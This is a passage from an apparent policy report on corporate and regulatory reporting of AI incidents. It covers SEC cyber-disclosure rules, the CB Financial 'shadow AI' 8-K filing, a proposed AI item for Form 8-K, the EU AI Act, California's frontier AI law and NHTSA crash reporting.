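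They also estimated when managers speak up, using the theory that companies can stay silent because investors don't know whether there is anything to disclose (Dye's model). The answer was that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. The monthly figures reproduce this number. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the worst attack that managers are willing to disclose, an average of 0.72% implies a worst case of 1.44%. For an attack of exactly that size, a manager gains nothing by staying silent, so silence must cost the same 1.44%. The cost of silence is the probability *p* that investors assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks:

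> p × 3.56% = 1.44%
>
> p ≈ 40%

The 40% is a rough estimate because the even spread is an assumption. The sample also leaves out withheld attacks that nobody discovered. Severe attacks are probably easier to discover, in which case the withheld attacks in the study were more severe than withheld attacks in general.

These results don't apply directly to the 307 AI incidents, nearly all of which were already public, and they aren't evidence that any of the 21 companies withheld one. They are more relevant to the failures that never reached the AIID. The unreported cyberattacks that later came to light were not mostly trivial, so these failures may not have been either.

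Clear reporting duties also seem to affect how managers trade. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it if state law clearly required them to report it. They were inclined to trade on news they had withheld when disclosure depended more on their own judgement.

### How guidance made warnings less informative

In October 2011, SEC staff issued guidance noting that no disclosure rule explicitly mentioned cybersecurity, but that several existing rules could still require companies to discuss it (SEC, 2023). The guidance created no new duty. Much the same is true of AI today.

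Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the SEC issued its guidance, companies with a cyber risk factor in their 10-K were more likely to report an incident later. After the guidance, the connection was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to warn about cyber risk whether or not they faced much of it.

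Invented figures for 100 companies, 14 of which later report an attack, show how this can happen:

| | Companies that warned | Of these, later attacked | Companies that didn't warn | Of these, later attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| After guidance | 90 | 13 (14%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |

In the first row, companies that gave a warning are three times as likely to be attacked as those that didn't. In the second row, an investor learns very little from a warning, although the companies are exactly as safe as before. The second row also has only ten companies without a warning, so a real difference would be hard to detect. Li and colleagues found that the length of the warnings was also related to later incidents, so an investor could learn something from how much a company wrote.

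AI warnings may have followed the same pattern as cybersecurity warnings, even without guidance. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose an AI risk rose from 12% to 83% in two years, according to the Conference Board. Guidance on AI could make those warnings more specific, but the experience with cybersecurity gives reason to doubt that it would make them better indicators of which companies are most likely to have AI failures.

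### The four-day rule

In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. It requires companies to describe the nature, scope and timing of any material cybersecurity incident and its actual or likely impact on them, as Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* explains. Companies had to comply from 18 December 2023.

The deadline is four business days after the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose a retailer discovers a break-in on Monday 1 June 2026 and concludes on Monday 22 June that investors would care about it. The report is due on Friday 26 June. The rule requires the retailer to make that decision without unreasonable delay. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the one exception to the deadline, which covers disclosures that would seriously endanger national security or public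 safety.

The 2023 rule also added a section to the annual 10-K where companies explain how they manage cyber risk and how their boards oversee it. Item 106 of Regulation S-K sets out what this section must contain.

### What companies have reported under it

At first, some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents that they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance issued a statement on the practice, and companies began to put such incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary "Other Events" item, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). The law firm's counts show how few companies have used the mandatory item:

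| Date of count | Companies that had used Item 1.05 | Companies that had used Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | 26 | 28 (since the May 2024 statement) |
| 21 May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

The first row comes from *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, and the second from ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Five companies had used both items by May 2026, so the total was 74 companies in almost two and a half years, under 2% of the roughly 4,700 on US exchanges. If the two counts were made on the same basis, only three more companies reported a material incident in the last fifteen months.

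*Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) cites a review by the law firm Paul Hastings of 75 early filings from 48 companies, up to October 2024. Companies made 78% of the filings within eight days of discovering the incident, but fewer than 10% of the companies specified its material impact. After a week, many of them probably didn't yet know the impact.

A doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), gives the best evidence on the rule's effects. After the rule took effect, companies were more likely to file an 8-K about a breach, so investors learned of breaches far sooner. The first 8-Ks after the rule were shorter and less specific than before, but they were more likely to discuss materiality, and companies more often followed them with another 8-K. Share prices reacted more strongly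 to 8-Ks than to other breach announcements, even after the thesis accounts for the incident's severity. The stronger reaction could mean that 8-Ks contain better information, or just that investors find them easier to notice and use.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that shares fell on average after an Item 1.05 report, and fell more at smaller companies. This fits the materiality test, since the loss from the same breach would be a larger share of a small company's value.

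The new annual section has had much less effect on prices. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of these sections from 10-Ks filed in 2024 and found that their quality varied, as measured by length, repetition and specificity. Markets hardly reacted to them, according to a summary from the University of Vaasa. The comparison with event reports is a little unfair, because event reports disclose bad news such as breaches, while the annual sections describe things like committee structures, which aren't news. Still, an investor who could have only one type of AI disclosure should probably choose event reports.

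None of this research can establish how many material breaches still go unreported. Seventy-four companies might be nearly all of those with something to report, or a small fraction of them. The AI study likewise doesn't establish how many of its 300 undisclosed incidents were material.

### Attempts to repeal the rule

On 10 April 2026, five financial trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cyber risk. According to freewritings.law, they argue that a separate section for cybersecurity gives too much weight to a single risk. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the associations ask for the same relief for foreign companies. A *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* to rescind Item 1.05 and its foreign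 equivalent is also before the SEC.

The April letter responded to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, who had ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K and invited comments (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Item 1.05 was still in use in May 2026, and in late November A&O Shearman said the review was still in progress. The firm expects the SEC to finalize its existing proposals in early 2027.

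One of those is the proposal to allow semiannual reports on a new Form 10-S. The SEC (2026) took comments until 6 July. The change would affect the disclosure of AI incidents because some appear only in quarterly reports. General Motors, for example, discussed its OnStar driving data in a 10-Q. With fewer regular reports, investors would depend more on the 8-K, which has no item for AI.

### An AI incident reported under the cyber rule

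In May 2026 a small Pennsylvania bank showed that the cyber rule can already reach some AI incidents. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes what happened at its subsidiary, Community Bank:

- **Tuesday 5 May:** the bank learned that an unauthorised AI application had been involved in the handling of non-public customer information.
- **Thursday 7 May:** the company decided that the incident was material.
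- **Monday 11 May:** it filed the 8-K, two business days before the deadline.

The exposed information included customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that an employee used the application to work more efficiently. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'* (2026) calls the filing the first of its kind under Item 1.05. It uses "shadow AI" to mean the unauthorised use of AI at work.

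CB Financial called the incident material because of "the volume and sensitive nature of the non-public information at issue". The bank's operations, payment systems and customer accounts kept working, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. CB Financial is small, with $1.58 billion in assets and a quarterly profit of $3.9 million (Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026)), but it didn't cite its size as the reason. It treated harm to its customers' privacy as important to investors in its own right.

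If other companies reasoned this way about AI, many more incidents could count as material, but one filing is weak evidence that they will. Confidentiality is central to a bank's business, and a cautious lawyer may have chosen to report an incident that the rule didn't strictly cover. A bank with a hundred times as many customers might also have judged a leak of the same size differently.

The passage reports an event better than several of the seven passages in the AI study. It would easily qualify as T1, and unlike Zillow's 8-K, it names AI as part of the problem. It doesn't identify the application or the person who used it, or give the number of customers affected.

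The case qualified because of the leak, not because of the AI. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. If the bank had approved an AI tool for scoring loans and the tool had wrongly rejected thousands of applicants, Item 1.05 would not apply, however many customers were harmed, because nothing unauthorised would have happened and no data would have leaked.

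### A proposal for an AI item

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose to fill this gap with a new item on Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05. Companies would report an AI incident if it had a material effect on the business. A new version of a model would not trigger a report, but these events could:

- a model failure that leads a lender to misprice loans
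- an outage of an AI system that interrupts a service
- an AI error for which the company has to compensate or otherwise help customers
- the sudden loss of an outside company's model on which a product depends

To find such events in time, companies would watch for unusual changes in figures that AI can affect, such as the share of loan applications they reject or how often a chatbot produces harmful output. The company's lawyers would investigate an unusual figure, but the figure alone wouldn't make the event material. A jump in rejections might have revealed the invented lender's faulty scoring tool months before a lawsuit did.

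The proposal would also have the SEC begin by issuing guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011. Companies would add a section to the 10-K on how they use and oversee AI and which outside suppliers they depend on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare these disclosures. The SEC would continue to prosecute false claims about AI.

Strauss and colleagues support their case with a collection of 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all were about business, such as licensing deals, partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up. A language model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings for which it had enough text, and found two-thirds of them positive:

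| Tone | Filings |
|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 |
| Negative | 1,367 |
| Neutral | 1,121 |

This shows what companies use the form for, but it doesn't measure missing incidents. Several 8-K items exist for deals and results, which companies naturally describe in positive terms, and a "negative" filing may be about weak sales. The counts for individual companies are more informative, because the companies with the most recorded AI incidents rarely use the 8-K to discuss AI. Over almost three years, Amazon made 14 of these filings, Meta 12, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

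A dedicated item would help because a company using it would have to acknowledge the role of AI, which Zillow never did in its 8-K, and anyone could collect the reports by item number.

A reporting rule for AI incidents would also force companies to decide when AI caused a problem, which is harder than recognising a security breach. Zillow's loss had several causes, and its lawyers could reasonably have argued that it was a pricing problem rather than an AI incident.

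The proposal's larger limit is that it keeps the materiality test. If most of the 300 undisclosed incidents were immaterial, the new item would barely change the study's 97.7% nondisclosure rate. It would mainly change how quickly and clearly investors heard about the few very costly failures.

### The SEC's reply

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, adopted a recommendation on disclosing AI's impact on companies' operations. The vote was 14 to two, with two abstentions, according to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*.

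The committee's preliminary advice was to require companies to define AI, report how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). A consistent definition within each filing would help investors who now can't tell whether "AI" refers to a chatbot or a warehouse robot. But a company could meet all three requirements without mentioning a serious AI failure that year.

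Atkins rejected the idea the same day. He said that the existing rules already require companies to report such information if it is material.

His argument is good for annual and quarterly reports, which already have places for material lawsuits, probable losses and known trends, whether or not AI is involved. A separate rule for each new technology would also make filings longer, and the cyber warnings suggest that some of the extra text would be useless.

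The argument is weaker for timing. Suppose an AI failure on 10 January drives away a tenth of a company's customers but causes no immediate write-down, closure or leak. The SEC allows only four business days to report a material cyberattack, but no item on Form 8-K specifically requires a report of this AI failure. The company might discuss the losses in its first-quarter 10-Q, due in May. If it had switched to semiannual reports with a similar deadline, investors might have to wait until August.

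The SEC's later plans suggest that new AI rules are unlikely. The disclosure reforms that A&O Shearman described in November 2026 concern executive pay, how often companies report and lighter duties for smaller companies. Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, which would make it hard to justify a requirement based on a particular technology or on harm to the public.

### Reports that go to authorities

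Other laws start from the harm instead of the investor. The most ambitious is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to the providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the EU country where it happened. Serious incidents include:

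- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. A provider must report even if it loses no money or has no listed shares. But the report goes to the authority, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so investors and the public may never see it.

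The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This would in practice delay Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

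California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

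The reporting rule for car crashes is older. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Unlike the EU and California authorities, NHTSA publishes data on individual crashes.

### Which of the 307 incidents the rules could reach

Many of the 307 incidents happened before these rules existed, so the comparison is about incidents of the same kind happening now:

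| Rule | Who reports | Who sees the report | Kinds of incident it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | Listed companies | Everyone | Material leaks and break-ins on the company's own systems |
| AI item proposed by Strauss and colleagues | Listed companies | Everyone | Costly failures such as Zillow's and Cruise's |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Serious harm in the EU from systems such as face recognition |
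| California's law | Developers of the largest models | State officials, with public summaries | Very few, if any |
| NHTSA's crash order | Makers and operators of automated cars | NHTSA, which publishes crash data | Many crashes involving Tesla, Waymo and Cruise |

The crash order probably covers the most incidents in this sample. Tesla, Waymo and Cruise account for 65 of the incidents, and many of these are crashes. Article 73 would cover few of them even if they had happened in Europe, because the AI Act leaves most car regulation to separate vehicle-safety laws.

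The largest gap in the reporting rules concerns speech and information. Misinformation, harmful content and errors by generative AI make up as much as 41% of the sample. A false answer from a chatbot usually involves no break-in, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Regulators would learn of such an incident only if it caused unusually serious harm, and investors only if it became expensive.

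The SEC's rules also don't cover most failures at private companies, and Chincholikar and Chawla had to exclude 243 incidents at such companies. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and had no regular filings in which to report incidents. The EU and California laws cover private developers but keep most details from the public.

Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012 for letting companies stay private for so long. Before that law, a large company generally had to start filing reports once it had 500 shareholders of record. The limit is now 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the wealth or income test for "accredited" investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, so a company could raise money from 3,000 people through ten vehicles and add only ten shareholders of record.

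The proposal would count the people behind each investment vehicle and narrow the exemption for employees. It would also require a company to register once it had raised a certain amount privately, such as $1 billion over its lifetime. Until a developer registers, shareholders in its listed backers get only indirect information about it. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, but each would have to describe a failure at the developer only if the failure was material to the investing company itself.
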